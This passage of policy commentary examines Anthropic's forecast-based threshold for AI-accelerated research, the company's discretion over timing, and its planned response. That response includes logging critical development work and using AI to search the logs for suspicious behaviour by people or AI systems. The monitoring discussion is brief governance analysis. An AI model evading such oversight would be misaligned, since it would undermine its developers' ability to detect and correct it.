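Outsiders cannot check this expectation. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. The material it redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. Without a date or a probability, nobody will be able to tell later whether the company's judgement was good.

A company also has more freedom over timing when a trigger depends on what it expects rather than what it measures. It could delay the announcement to avoid costly duties or make it early to impress investors, and a company issuing a share prospectus has some reason to do either. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so. But Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and a trigger is less useful to governments and other developers if they learn about it from a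 financial filing.

Anthropic's planned response is fairly modest. It plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

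Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the original filing, concludes that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company believes it would lose to its rivals without such AI. A threshold for AI-accelerated research is therefore a warning of a result that the company is working to bring about. The threshold can lead the company to watch its research more closely, but a company in this position is unlikely to slow down alone.

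Acting on a forecast is easier to justify because the required response is modest. Anthropic loses little if it starts keeping better records of its research a few months too soon. If the trigger required it to stop training new models, the company would lose far more by acting early, and it would have strong reason to wait for observed proof before declaring that the trigger had been met.

A policy could respond to an expected doubling with preparations, such as monitoring and security work, and to an observed doubling with restrictions. So that others can check the expectation, the company could give an outside evaluator a dated forecast with probabilities. The evaluator would publish and score the forecast once it was no longer commercially sensitive. Anthropic says it is still assessing the data and working out what meeting the threshold implies, and that further reports will follow.
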